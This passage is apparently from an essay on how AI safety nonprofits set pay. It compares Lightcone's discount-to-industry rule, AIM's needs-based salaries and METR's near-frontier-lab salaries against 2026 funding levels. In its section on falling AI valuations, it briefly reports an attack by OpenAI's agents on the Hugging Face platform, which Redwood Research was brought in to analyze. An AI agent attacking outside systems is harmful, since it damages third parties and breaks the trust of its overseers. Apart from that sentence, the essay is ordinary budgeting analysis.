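The critic's argument is stronger for safety research, because nearly all of its benefits go to people other than the employer and the employee. In practice, though, only a few donors fund it, and someone has to cover the rest. The analogy also doesn't justify a discount of 30% rather than 10% or 50%. A more practical defense was that Lightcone competes with other nonprofits as well as with companies. If those nonprofits pay 40% below industry, their employees would get a raise by moving to Lightcone at a 30% discount.

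Three years later, when Lightcone was short of money, a prospective donor suggested halving salaries. That would have saved about $700,000 a year, against a projected annual shortfall of $1.9 million. Habryka replied that Lightcone's staff were good enough to find well-paid work elsewhere, and that nobody should have to take a pay cut of more than 30% to do this work. He was treating the 70% as a minimum, whereas it worked more like a maximum at the Long-Term Future Fund, where managers cut high requests and tended to leave low ones alone.

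In December 2025 Lightcone Infrastructure described its policy as paying approximately 70% of what Habryka was "quite confident" a person could make in industry. It added that it had not raised salaries for quite a while and was drifting below that level. It didn't say how far, but if industry pay rises 5% a year, a frozen salary falls from 70% of the benchmark to about 63% in two years and 60% in three. An organization can keep paying a fixed share only if it updates its benchmark and can afford the raises. This is hardly a problem during a one-year seed grant, but an organization that starts at 70% will need a larger second grant to stay there as industry pay rises.

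### Seventy percent of what?

Lightcone kept its rate at 70% but changed its benchmark for industry pay. In 2021 Habryka agreed that "competitive" meant roughly the highest offer a person could get, apart from extreme cases such as founding a hugely successful company. By 2024 the benchmark was a conservative figure for industry pay in a fairly similar job. For someone with a top offer of $450,000 who could count on $250,000, "70% of industry pay" could fairly mean $315,000 under the first definition or $175,000 under the second.

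The benchmark matters even more for people with lab offers. The following table sets salaries at the same 70% of several benchmarks and shows how many people the $400,000 salary pool would fund for a year at each salary.

| Benchmark | Amount | 70% | People paid from $400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bay Area pay implied by Lightcone's starting salary, 2021 | $214,000 | $150,000 | 2.7 |
| Median research engineer salary on Fast AI Jobs, 2026 | $300,000 | $210,000 | 1.9 |
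| Anthropic alignment research, bottom of advertised base salary range, March 2026 | $350,000 | $245,000 | 1.6 |
| Same job, top of range | $500,000 | $350,000 | 1.1 |
| Mid-level OpenAI researcher, total compensation including equity, rough 2026 estimate | $1 million | $700,000 | 0.6 |

The highest salary is almost five times the lowest, while going from 60% to 80% of the same benchmark raises pay by only a third. The choice of benchmark therefore matters more than the percentage, which is a reason for founders and funders to agree on the benchmark first.

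The Long-Term Future Fund's grants suggest that its managers usually assumed industry pay near the bottom of this table, or lower. Between October 2022 and April 2023 the fund approved year-long alignment research stipends of $96,000 (twice), $100,000 and $120,000, as well as some much smaller ones and Alexander Turner's $220,000. If the four larger amounts were each 70% of industry pay, that pay was about $137,000, $143,000, $171,000 and, for Turner, $314,000. Seventy percent of the $400,000 that Parikh thought some grantees could earn at a lab would have been $280,000, more than any of them received. The public entries don't show whether the applicants were junior, lived in cheaper countries or asked for less than they could have had, but the fund was not routinely paying 70% of lab salaries.

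Equity makes the comparison even harder. Suppose a lab offers a researcher $350,000 in salary and $650,000 a year in shares. A nonprofit that pays 70% of the salary offers $245,000. It can truthfully call this a 30% discount, but the researcher would give up more than 75% of the whole offer. Risky shares are still worth something, so the researcher will probably count them, even if the nonprofit leaves them out because their value could fall before they vest.

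Most seed budgets could not cover the rule if equity counted in full, since one salary of $700,000 exceeds the entire $600,000 grant. Leaving equity out keeps the rule affordable, but the rule then no longer limits the sacrifice to 30%, as Habryka intended. Fixed-discount pay therefore works best for people whose alternative is an ordinary technology job paid mainly in cash. The fund's managers seem to have accepted this when they stopped offering the full 70% to people who could earn $300,000.

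Even among people with no lab offer, the rule produces unequal pay for the same work. An engineer who could earn $250,000 elsewhere gets $175,000, while a philosopher who could earn $100,000 gets $70,000. Both give up 30%, but the engineer earns $105,000 a year more. An organization can narrow the difference by using one benchmark for each role instead of one for each person, such as the local salary of a mid-level machine-learning engineer for everyone who does research. The philosopher then earns well above their market rate, and anyone with an unusually good outside offer takes a cut of more than 30%.

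## Paying what each person needs

Under needs-based pay, an engineer and a philosopher earn the same if their rent and family costs are the same, and the philosopher earns more if only the philosopher has children.

The most detailed example comes from AIM (Ambitious Impact, formerly Charity Entrepreneurship), a London nonprofit that trains people to start charities, matches them with co-founders and presents their plans to a network of seed donors. Most of its charities work on global health or animal welfare, and it does not usually work on AI safety. Like the founders of a new AI safety group, the founders it trains have to pay themselves out of a small first grant, but probably few of them are turning down jobs at frontier labs.

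### The case for frugality

Shortly before AIM revised its pay policy in 2026, all its staff earned roughly £42,000 to £55,000 for full-time work, with a median of about £49,000. Ambitious Impact's *Chief Executive Officer* (2025), a job advertisement, describes how it set these salaries. AIM started from the staff median, then about £45,000, and adjusted it for living costs, personal needs, the cost to the organization and how hard the job was to fill. It tried to keep the result within one standard deviation of the median, or £39,000 to £52,000. The chief executive at the time, a co-founder, took the lowest salary, £35,000. For comparison, 80,000 Hours (2025), a London nonprofit that gives career advice, offered about £60,000 to a good candidate with no relevant experience.

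AIM already described its pay as needs-based, but people's needs changed their pay very little. Ambitious Impact (2024) advertised a director's job at £40,000 to £50,000 and said the salary might go up to £80,000 for an ideal candidate, but nobody at AIM had earned more than about £60,000 before the new policy.

AIM had several reasons for holding pay down. Staff account for more than half of its spending, and money it doesn't spend on them can go to charities that fight poverty or factory farming. It broadly accepts the philosopher Peter Singer's argument that taking much more than you need is hard to justify when others have so much less. With about 20 staff, paying each of them £10,000 less saves £200,000 a year. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Incubation Program* puts the average seed grant at £120,000, so that saving would fund one new charity and most of a second.

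Pay that ignored seniority and length of service also gave people little to argue about, and AIM thought it attracted staff who cared about the mission. AIM thought the most important benefit was the example it set for new charities, which take their spending habits partly from AIM. If a dozen new charities each have two founders who take £5,000 less because of that example, donors save £120,000 a year, enough for one more average grant.

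The case for paying each person what they need is most persuasive when money is scarce, as Ambitious Impact (AIM) says it was for most of its history. By October 2025, that had changed. AIM's *Research Managers (Human Wellbeing & Animal Welfare)*, a job advertisement offering £40,000 to £50,000, said that a shortage of people and ideas, rather than funding, kept AIM from launching more charities. Such an organization can lose more by missing a good candidate than it gains by saving a few thousand pounds on salary.

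### Why AIM changed course

At least three times in 18 months, AIM lost its first choice for a job over a salary gap of around £5,000 a year. Salary was also the most common reason promising people gave for declining when AIM approached them directly.

Meeting those three candidates' requests would have cost about £15,000 a year. But under a flat pay scale, a raise for one new hire is hard to defend unless everyone gets it, and £5,000 each for 20 people is £100,000. Needs-based pay avoids this cost if it actually varies from person to person, because the organization pays more only to the people who would otherwise say no.

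A staff survey in April 2026 found trouble among the people who had said yes:

- 35% were at least somewhat likely to look for another job within a year if their salary stayed the same.
- 47% relied on a partner, family or friends to make their finances work.
- 88% were saving less for the long term than they wanted to.

Staff also tended to feel uncomfortable asking for a salary that met their needs, and AIM's write-up of the survey described a subtle culture of shame about having financial needs at all. This undermined the old policy, since an employer can't adjust pay to needs that people are embarrassed to mention.

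The survey was small. AIM did not publish how many people answered, but the percentages all fit 17 respondents, which would be most of its staff. The 35% would then be six people and the 47% eight. Respondents also knew AIM was reviewing their pay, so they had an interest in the result. Relying on a partner does not necessarily show that pay is too low, since many couples share costs at any income. The lost candidates are better evidence than the survey because they turned the jobs down.

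AIM had hoped its low salaries would attract people who cared about its mission, but it concluded that they also favored people with savings, family money, a higher-earning partner or few needs. Such pay would exclude a committed applicant with two children and no savings but could still attract a less committed one with rich parents.

### How the new policy works

AIM considered replacing needs-based pay. It reviewed the salary policies of ten other organizations, compared the principles behind them, and tried a draft on part of its team. It kept the needs-based principle, which 94% of staff supported in the survey, but revised how to apply it. Lawyers reviewed the policy because it was so unusual, and the board then approved it.

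A full-time salary in London can now be anywhere from £40,000 to £90,000 before tax. AIM sets each one as follows:

1. The employee fills in a budget template, which AIM never sees, to work out what a modest and sustainable life costs.
2. The employee converts that sum into a salary before tax, with help from the operations team if needed.
3. The employee asks for a single figure and names the main circumstances behind it, such as dependents, health or existing debt.
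4. AIM accepts the request if it fits the policy and AIM can responsibly afford it. It does not haggle, question anyone's way of life or rule on which needs are valid.
5. AIM reviews salaries every April, and sooner if someone's circumstances change.

AIM gives worked examples to show what a reasonable salary request looks like, and members of its executive team have shared their own requests and reasoning. AIM does not consider seniority, experience, performance or market pay when setting salaries.

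Outside London, the range moves by half the difference in living costs, as measured by Numbeo, a website that compares prices between cities. If living costs are 30% lower, for example, the range falls by 15%, to £34,000–£76,500. Adjusting by only half leaves people in cheaper cities somewhat better off than their London colleagues and people in more expensive cities somewhat worse off.

Tax is one reason the range has to be wide. A British employee keeps about 58 pence of each extra pound above roughly £50,000. Someone on £50,000 who needs another £1,000 a month for childcare therefore has to ask for a raise of almost £21,000, to about £71,000, which the old policy didn't allow.

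Average pay rose by roughly £10,000 once staff had made their requests. If the old average was close to the £49,000 median, it is now about £59,000, a fifth more. AIM noted that the requests were close to what the survey had predicted and well below the ceiling, and inferred that the old salaries had not left most existing staff drastically short of what they needed. That may be right, but the culture of shame described in the survey could also have kept requests down. AIM expects future hires to use more of the range, because people with higher needs were less likely to join or stay under the old policy.

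### What founders pay themselves

AIM pays founders a stipend during its two-month training program, before they have a charity to pay them. Until 2026 the usual stipend was £1,900 a month (about $30,500 a year), and inflation had cut its real value by around 17% since 2022. Participants could ask for more, but AIM discouraged it. They now choose an amount based on their needs, normally $2,000 to $5,000 a month, and AIM will go well above that for people with higher costs. The bottom of the new range is below the old default, so someone with cheap rent and no dependents may take less than before. As a charity, AIM can pay stipends to cover the cost of taking part but not to enrich participants. Anyone who ends up not starting a charity can receive three more months' stipend, according to Charity Entrepreneurship's FAQ.

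Once a charity exists, its founders set their own pay. In an earlier account, Charity Entrepreneurship said that founders write their own budgets, including salaries, and submit them to about 30 independent donors, who decide what to fund and send the money straight to the founders. Grants had ranged from $25,000, for founders confident of raising more elsewhere, to $240,000, for a pair who wanted their whole first year covered. Some founders had children and mortgages to pay for, while others could manage on a small grant.

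The donors therefore limit founder pay even though AIM does not. Future donors will also look at what the charity achieved in its first year and what it cost. In global health they can compare the charity with established ones that save lives at a known cost, so a high founder salary makes the second grant harder to win.

AIM found that founders' salaries clustered in a narrow range, even though founders' lives differ enough that their salaries should have varied widely. It suspected that founders were copying AIM and each other, and that people with higher needs were not founding charities at all. It had also heard that some founders who followed its example were under financial strain, sometimes serious.

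AIM now advises founders to work out what a modest, sustainable life costs them and to pay themselves that amount. AIM sets no ceiling. It makes an exception for the first year, when founders can reasonably take less and put off some long-term saving while they find out whether the charity works. A salary too low for a career can be bearable for twelve months. If two founders each take £10,000 less, they save £20,000, which is a sixth of an average seed grant, or two more months of runway on a one-year budget. Low first-year pay also lets donors test more charities with the same money, which is useful when some will fail.

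AIM says a lean year should not involve debt or irrational risks. It also argues that money worries lead to bad decisions and wasted time, and that beneficiaries would lose far more from losing an excellent founder than from paying a livable salary. Coordinal's founders went further than putting off saving, since they lived on their savings while they raised money.

### Will everyone ask for the maximum?

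Almost everyone outside AIM who heard about the plan predicted that all staff would ask for the highest salary allowed. If 20 people each received £90,000, AIM would spend about £620,000 a year more than it does at an average of £59,000, enough to fund five average seed grants.

Laboratory experiments give the prediction some support. Niehoff and Schreck (2024), in *Re-examining the effect of wage delegation*, had 410 people play an online game as firms and workers. Wages could range from 20 to 120 units. The worker chose an effort level from 0.1 to 1, with higher effort costing the worker more. The firm earned (240 − wage) × effort. A purely selfish worker who could set the wage would take 120 and make the least effort, leaving the firm with 12.

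Workers whose firms let them choose their own wages took an average of about 105, against 58 to 70 when the firm kept the decision. But they also worked harder, and their firms earned about 86 units, the same as or slightly more than firms that never had the option of letting workers choose. Dealing with the same partner every round did not lead workers to choose lower wages. IZA World of Labor's *Should firms allow workers to choose their own wage?* describes the original laboratory version of the game, in which wages were even closer to the maximum.

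People showed more restraint in a real job, a half-day of filing business reports. Jeworrek and Mertins (2019), in *Wage delegation in the field*, found that employees allowed to choose their own pay limited what they took and performed better. According to an earlier write-up, *Do Self-Determined Wages Really Improve Employees Performance?*, employees who chose their wage took about 20% more and did about 12% more work, so each unit of work cost the employer roughly 7% more.

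AIM's average also rose by about 20%, though the match probably means little. The game is a better comparison. Workers in it went about 85% of the way from the lowest wage to the highest, while AIM's staff went less than 40% of the way. AIM's staff had to give colleagues a reason for their figure, AIM had chosen them partly for their values, and the money they didn't take could go to people or animals they wanted to help. IZA World of Labor notes that companies with similar policies, such as the Brazilian manufacturer Semco, offer the choice only to employees they trust.

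The problem this objection predicts has not occurred at AIM so far, but the evidence covers one round of requests by a small group that had already accepted low pay. AIM thinks the policy needs a very particular culture, in which people feel free to ask for what they need and still hold back. A larger organization, or one that hires quickly from industry, could find this hard to maintain. The only protection AIM describes is refusing requests it can't afford or that don't fit the policy, and AIM would find it difficult to do that often without starting to negotiate.

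### Unequal pay for equal work

Of two people who do the same job equally well at AIM, one can now earn £45,000 and the other £80,000. AIM replies that a flat salary is also unequal, because the same modest life costs more for someone with children, an illness or old debts. Equal pay then gives one person more than they need and another too little.

AIM's staff almost unanimously supported the principle, but people who wanted to earn more for better work had less reason to join. The idea is less popular elsewhere. When Animal Charity Evaluators asked animal charities what mainly determined their approach to pay, 25% mentioned individual needs and 40% mentioned market rates.

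Resentment could also harm the work. *Social Comparisons in Wage Delegation* (Charness, 2013) reports experiments in which workers' performance depended on how their wages, and their right to set them, compared with a co-worker's. Unequal rights had a larger effect than unequal wages. AIM avoids unequal rights by giving all its staff the same right to set their pay, but their pay still differs.

Needs-based pay also offers no raise for doing a job well. An ambitious employee may want a raise as a sign of progress, even without needing the money, and may leave to get one. Because salaries don't depend on what people could earn elsewhere, those with the best outside offers give up the most income.

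### Will better-paid staff jobs draw people away from founding?

A reader asked AIM whether its new salaries would tempt potential founders into staff jobs, since many seed grants are too small to pay two founders £90,000 each. Those two salaries would total £180,000, or one and a half times the average grant of £120,000. Even paying two founders £40,000 each would use two-thirds of the average grant before on-costs.

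AIM expects the change to increase the supply of founders. It said that many people drawn to its program want to be founders rather than staff, and that founders who take jobs at AIM often do so when they don't want to start an organization. AIM has few jobs for founders. Only four of its 20 or more staff had been through the program as founders, and three of those four worked on its programs, where that experience is most useful. AIM also hopes better pay will bring more people into its network than it could hire.

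The point about numbers is the strongest. AIM launches about a dozen charities a year, which takes roughly two dozen founders if each charity has two, and it could hire only a few of those founders. The hope that higher pay will attract new founders is still untested. AI safety founders also have far more job options, because a frontier lab with thousands of employees can hire as many of them as it likes.

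### Needs-based pay in an AI safety budget

A small AI safety group could gain a lot from paying by need. Suppose again that a founder has a $600,000 grant, with $400,000 for a year's salaries. The four people the founder wants need $70,000, $80,000, $100,000 and $150,000, which adds up to exactly $400,000. Paying everyone $150,000 would cost $600,000, and paying everyone $100,000 would lose the fourth person.

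Paying people according to need gives the founder a reason to prefer applicants who need less. Choosing someone who needs $70,000 over an equally qualified parent who needs $150,000 frees $80,000 for another hire. Hiring this way would shut out the people the policy is meant to help, and it could be illegal discrimination. A founder can reduce this risk by deciding whom to hire before asking what they need, but would then have to keep some money in reserve.

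AIM's salary figures do not transfer well to AI safety. Its ceiling of £90,000 is about $120,000, roughly a third of the $350,000 at the bottom of Anthropic's March 2026 range for alignment research. Raising salaries by £5,000 or £10,000 can win back a candidate who was choosing between charities, but it would make little difference to someone with a lab offer. Needs-based pay is more useful for people who have already decided to turn down lab money and still have a mortgage to pay.

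Experienced people may also see their needs as going beyond living costs. *On Meeting the Legitimate Needs of Mid-Career Talent*, an essay prompted by interviews with senior people in AI assurance (checking that AI systems are safe and reliable), lists at least two years of secure funding, a role that looks impressive on a résumé, and pay somewhat related to what they could earn elsewhere. The essay suggests that a nonprofit can reasonably ask for a pay cut of at most about 50%. That figure is a rough judgment from data on how salaries vary with employer size and pay level, and it doesn't count lost equity. By this standard, someone with a $350,000 lab salary should get at least $175,000, however low their living costs.

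The demand for two years of funding is hard to reconcile with a lean first year. A young founder may be happy to live on little for a year without knowing what comes next, but someone with a family may refuse a one-year job at any salary a nonprofit could pay. If the $600,000 had to last two years, with other costs at $10,000 a month, it would leave $150,000 a year for salaries, enough only for the one person who needs that much.

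## Paying close to frontier-lab salaries

METR, the Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, is the clearest example of pay close to frontier-lab salaries. Its *Careers* page advertises "base salaries competitive with top AI labs", along with 21 weeks of parental leave, two catered meals a day and a retirement match of up to 8% of salary. On a $300,000 salary, the match is worth up to $24,000 a year.

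METR used to compare its pay with that of a lower-paying group of employers. An older notice for general applicants, still online in June 2026, describes pay as competitive with Bay Area technology jobs, "excluding equity". Benefits then were mainly health and disability insurance and a mental health allowance. METR's salaries are now higher but still come without equity.

### METR's salaries from 2024 to 2026

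A METR posting online by May 2024 offered research scientists $158,000 to $365,000. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research* listed $250,000 to $450,000 in March 2026. By June, METR (2026) had raised the range to $285,548 to $503,116 and was open to paying "much higher" for exceptional researchers.

Anthropic's postings for alignment research from about the same dates show how much of the gap METR has closed:

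| | METR, researchers | Anthropic, alignment research | METR's minimum and maximum as a share of Anthropic's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $158,000–$365,000 | $280,000–$600,000 | 56% and 61% |
| 2026 | $285,548–$503,116 (June) | $350,000–$500,000 (March) | 82% and 101% |

These are advertised base salaries, and the METR jobs are not quite the same. In 2024 METR advertised separately for research engineers, at $180,000 to $420,000. The 2026 job combines scientists, engineers and research team leads, so some of the rise in the maximum may come from including more senior people. The minimum rose 81% and the maximum 38%, and the minimum probably matters more to a typical recruit. METR says the range for one job in 2024 went up to $555,000, so it was already offering some people lab-level pay.

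METR also pays well outside research. Its 2024 posting for a *Head of People*, who would run hiring and staff matters, offered $275,000 to $315,000, or roughly $180,000 to $240,000 for a less senior candidate with a narrower job. Security specialists earn the most, with an August 2026 posting for a *Platform Engineer, Application Security* offering $328,000 to $579,000. Both ends of that range are 15% higher than those of the researchers' range, which suggests that METR adds a fixed percentage for security skills.

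METR had good reason to want those skills. *METR DFIR Role* (Ottenheimer, 2026), a scathing post on a security blog, notes that METR advertised for a cyberforensics specialist in the same week that it disclosed a theft. Someone had used a stolen key for three weeks before METR noticed, spending roughly $600,000 of credits, as much as the whole seed grant in the earlier example.

A new organization can't simply copy METR's pay. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher, founded METR in 2022, and it had 35 staff by August 2026, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* lists a long record of work that funders can judge, including independent safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenAI as early as 2022. If METR's staff earned an average of $350,000, an illustrative figure, its salaries and on-costs would total about $14.7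 million a year, more than 24 grants of $600,000.

### The argument for paying market rates

*Considerations on Compensation* makes the fullest case for market pay. Its author was a software engineer who donated to safety organizations instead of working for one.

Some of the people a well-funded organization could hire already agree with its mission but are earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate part of the income. The essay gives several reasons why they stay in industry. A few may not know that any safety nonprofit pays close to market rates. Others want children or a house within reach of the office, and a typical nonprofit salary in the Bay Area may not cover either. Even a well-paid engineer with a mortgage and two children can't easily go back to living on less. Needs-based pay could help them too, but their needs would have to fit under its ceiling, and they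 would have to tell an employer about their circumstances, which near-lab pay would not require.

People also worry that the job won't last. An engineer who has taken a pay cut has less saved when the grant ends or the cause no longer seems so urgent, and may have fallen behind professionally. The essay suggests that this loss of career capital (the skills, contacts and reputation that lead to later jobs) could easily exceed the pay cut itself. For example, an engineer who leaves a $300,000 job for one at $210,000 and returns to industry after three years gives up $270,000 in pay. If they then earn $30,000 a year less than they otherwise would have for the next ten years, they lose another $300,000.

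That argument applies best to engineers who do ordinary software work at a nonprofit. The essay makes an exception for organizations that do large-scale machine-learning research, because experience there looks as good on a résumé as experience at a technology company. METR's researchers test the newest models and deal directly with the labs, so their experience should make it easy to get hired by one. Experience at a two-person start-up that nobody has heard of would help less.

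The essay doesn't count the donations lost when a nonprofit hires someone who earns to give. Suppose an engineer earns $400,000 and donates $100,000 to safety work. A nonprofit could offer $300,000 and leave the engineer about as well off, but the donations would stop. The hire would cost the cause $400,000 a year in salary and lost donations. At the same salary, hiring someone who gives to other causes, or doesn't give at all, would cost it less.

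According to the essay, a larger gain would come from engineers who have never heard of the mission. Many of them follow what the big technology companies pay, so news that a nonprofit pays as much would spread on technology forums and attract some of them. METR got this kind of publicity when 金融界, a Chinese financial news site, put METR's $500,000 salary in a headline, though the headline was about METR's difficulty finding enough people even at that salary. The essay acknowledges that more money won't persuade people who know the cause and doubt that it matters, and that it may attract applicants who only pretend to care.

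High salaries can also draw ridicule. Ottenheimer explained the cyberforensics range of $402,048 to $578,583 as "because YOLO". According to the essay, the damage hardly depends on the amount, because most readers would react to a headline about a nonprofit paying engineers $300,000 much as they would to one about half a million. That is plausible for the general public, but it does little to help a group whose donors object to both salaries.

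What I find most persuasive in the essay is its point about time.

An organization that has money and is in a hurry gains little by paying the least a candidate will accept. It should want more good applicants than it can hire. If useful safety work has to happen within a few years, leaving a job empty for six months while a founder looks for someone cheaper is a serious loss.

### What a higher salary has to buy

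The main objection is cost. Suppose one researcher costs $250,000 a year in total and a better one costs $450,000. If good people are easy to find at the lower cost, the better researcher has to be worth 1.8 times as much to justify the higher cost. A budget of $2.25 million a year would employ five people at the higher cost or nine at the lower.

The ratio falls when researchers have large costs besides pay. If each also uses $150,000 a year of compute and management time, the full costs are $600,000 and $400,000, and the better researcher only has to be worth 1.5 times as much. Near-lab pay therefore makes more sense for a group that runs large experiments than for one whose staff mostly read and write.

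The figure of 1.8 also assumes that the organization could spend the savings on more people of the same quality. If it has one job to fill and can't find a second good person at $250,000, the savings buy no extra research. It should then ask whether the better work is worth the extra $200,000. Let V be the most its funder would pay for a year of the cheaper researcher's work, and let q be how many times as valuable the better researcher's work is. The better researcher is the right choice if

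qV − $450,000 > V − $250,000, or q > 1 + $200,000 ÷ V.

| Value of the cheaper researcher's year (V) | How many times as valuable the better researcher must be (q) |
|---|---|
| $250,000 | 1.8 |
| $500,000 | 1.4 |
| $1 million | 1.2 |

V depends on how much money the funder has. A funder with little money has other good uses for every dollar and won't pay much more than $250,000 for the year's work. A funder with more money than good projects will pay a lot more for the same work, so a small improvement in quality can justify the higher salary. If nobody suitable will take the job for less, even an ordinary researcher is worth hiring at $450,000 once V exceeds that.

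An organization that pays a new hire more may also have to raise the salaries of its existing staff. Suppose five people earn $200,000 each and a sixth will only come for $300,000. If the organization has to raise everyone to the same level, it pays the newcomer $300,000 and the other five an extra $100,000 each, which adds $800,000 a year to the payroll. The payroll rises by 80% for 20% more staff, and the same $800,000 would have paid four new people at the old salary.

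This cost grows with the number of existing employees. Hiring the newcomer costs $400,000 if one colleague's salary must be raised to $300,000, and $3.8 million if 35 colleagues need the same raise. Near-lab pay is therefore cheapest to introduce before an organization has hired anyone, when it also has the least money.

The cost per newcomer is lower if the raise attracts several people. If it brings in five newcomers instead of one, the payroll rises by $2 million, from $1 million to $3 million, which is $400,000 per newcomer. The raises may also keep existing staff who would otherwise have left.

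### The supply of money in 2026

Safety funders have much more money than they did a year ago. Manifund estimates what the largest of them give to AI safety:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | none | $250 million |
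| Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed by Jaan Tallinn | $35 million | $30 million |
| Total | $525 million | $1.73 billion |

Some of these numbers are rough. The 2026 figure for Longview is its half-year total multiplied by two, and the OpenAI Foundation's is a guess based on the grants it has announced. Even so, a tripling is too large to come from rounding. Raising the cost of each of 1,000 researchers from $250,000 to $450,000 would take an extra $200 million a year, about 12% of the 2026 total. The field as a whole could afford that, but many organizations could not.

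More money may come from the AI companies' own wealth. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company has pledged 5% of its shares to charity. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, that pledge is worth $75 billion. The seven founders have also said they will give away 80% of their equity. Dario and Daniela Amodei's stakes were worth about $19.9 billion each at the offering. If the other five founders hold about as much, their pledges and the Amodeis' total roughly $111 billion.

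Before the offering, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets if both went public as planned. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, calculated that if donors spent 10% of those assets each year, they would give away around $40 billion, four to five times as much as the Gates Foundation. Most of it could go to causes other than AI safety, and Berger had "basically no idea" how much would come through Coefficient Giving. But if 1% of the $40 billion went to safety organizations, that $400 million would pay for almost 900 researchers at $450,000 each.

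Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, more than 50% above the year before, and was on track for $2 billion in 2026 (Berger, 2026, *2025 Letter from the CEO*).

AI safety grantmakers are in short supply. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimated that there were 30 to 60 worldwide and expected them to direct more than $1 billion a year soon. At $1 billion, they would direct an average of $17 million to $33 million each. Hazell works at Coefficient Giving and was encouraging readers to become grantmakers, but the past year's job advertisements and bounties are consistent with a real shortage. Founders are also scarce. Coefficient Giving's call for founders describes "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns".

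Both shortages are reasons to pay more. A grantmaker probably needs about as long to evaluate a $2 million proposal for four well-paid people as a $1 million proposal for four people on ordinary nonprofit salaries. If grantmakers' time is scarcer than money, the extra million is easier to spare than the hours needed to find a second team. And if no one has yet founded an organization to work on a problem, turning down an expensive founder may mean that nobody works on it.

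Global health gives a rough idea of how much less good a dollar does when funders have more money. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving halved its funding threshold this year, from 2,000 times its benchmark to 1,000 times. The weakest grant it will now make does about half as much good per dollar as before, so each dollar spent on salaries displaces about half as much good elsewhere. If the same happened in AI safety, a year's work that was worth $250,000 to a funder would be worth $500,000, and the better researcher in the example would have to be 1.4 times as valuable instead of 1.8. AI safety funders publish no comparable threshold, so nobody can check how far theirs has moved.

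Higher pay does not by itself create more researchers, at least in the short run. If METR raises its pay and hires from another safety nonprofit, which then raises its own pay to win someone back, donors spend more for the same number of researchers. Near-lab pay helps the field only to the extent that it draws people from outside, keeps people who would otherwise leave for a lab, or moves researchers to more important work.

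### If AI valuations fall

Much of this new money is in AI company shares or depends on them. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argued that independent scrutiny of the labs now rises and falls with their own valuations. One example was Redwood Research, which had received $36 million from Coefficient Giving. OpenAI brought in Redwood to help analyze an attack by OpenAI's agents on the Hugging Face platform.

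Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked a handful of people in the field how likely the frontier labs were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One thought the chance was "not that low" and would have guessed more than the 10% that Claude, Anthropic's model, suggested. Chen also suspected that older donors, such as Tallinn and Coefficient Giving's main funder Dustin Moskovitz, have much of their wealth tied up in AI. If so, an organization with grants from several of them has less diversified funding than it appears to.

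An 80% fall would reduce the value of $370 billion in lab shares to $74 billion, and annual giving at 10% of that value would drop from $37 billion to $7.4 billion. Donors who had already sold their shares would lose less. Effective altruism had a similar sudden loss in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange collapsed and charities lost grants they had been counting on. Semafor's *Tech IPOs set up windfall for effective-altruist philanthropy* (2026) contrasts the expected windfall with his downfall.

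High salaries use up reserves faster, which gives an organization less time to recover from a setback. With ten staff who each cost $450,000 a year, a reserve of $4.5 million lasts one year. At $250,000 each, it lasts almost 22 months. Pay is also hard to cut, especially for people who took the job because the salary would cover a mortgage.

A crash would make high pay less necessary, however. The labs would probably hire fewer people and offer less, and their shares would look less attractive, so a nonprofit that survived the first year could recruit at lower salaries. One of Chen's respondents also wondered whether safety funding would matter much less after a crash, presumably because AI would be advancing more slowly. A founder can prepare by asking for several years' money up front, or by paying part of the premium as a signing bonus, which the organization wouldn't have to pay again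 each year.

### One or two expensive hires in a seed budget

A small seed grant can't support near-lab pay for a whole team. The $600,000 grant leaves $400,000 for a year's salaries. Paying one engineer $285,548, the bottom of METR's 2026 range for researchers, would leave about $114,000 for everyone else, enough for the founder or two junior staff at $57,000 each. Paying the engineer $350,000, the bottom of Anthropic's range, would leave only $50,000.

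The largest first grants, such as Coefficient Giving's pre-seed grants of up to $2 million, allow more choice in setting salaries. Divided in the same proportions as before, a $2 million grant provides about $1.33 million for a year's salaries. That is enough to pay four people $333,000 each, or two key people $300,000 each and seven others $100,000 each. If the grant has to last 18 months and the total for other costs doesn't change, the four salaries fall to $222,000 a year, which is no longer close to what a lab pays.

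A younger organization can also pay a great deal for a particular job. In *Engineering Lead*, ARC Evals, METR's predecessor, offered about $250,000 to $400,000 for someone to run the software platform that all its evaluations depended on. ARC Evals had advantages that most new groups lack, since it grew up inside an existing nonprofit and already worked with the labs. But paying well for this job makes sense for a smaller organization too. If four researchers can't run their experiments until someone builds the platform, a three-month delay wastes a year of researchers' time.

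A founder considering an expensive hire should therefore look for work that holds up everyone else, that the existing team can't do, and that needs someone every week. Contractors are cheaper for work that comes in bursts, and Lyptus uses professional hackers this way. It estimates that two of them cost $30,000 a week, so ten weeks cost as much as a $300,000 salary before on-costs.

The other staff's pay expectations are the harder problem. In the $2 million example, the two key hires earn three times as much as their seven colleagues. If each colleague asks for and gets a $30,000 raise, the payroll rises by $210,000 to $1.51 million, well over budget. Counting those raises, each key hire costs $405,000 instead of $300,000.

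METR's security premium suggests a way to limit this. When an organization adds a stated percentage for a scarce skill, colleagues know why salaries differ, and anyone who acquires the skill can get the same premium. This works less well if the premium is 200% instead of 15%. A founder may have to raise the lower salaries and hire fewer people, for instance five at $140,000 instead of seven at $100,000, for the same total of $700,000.

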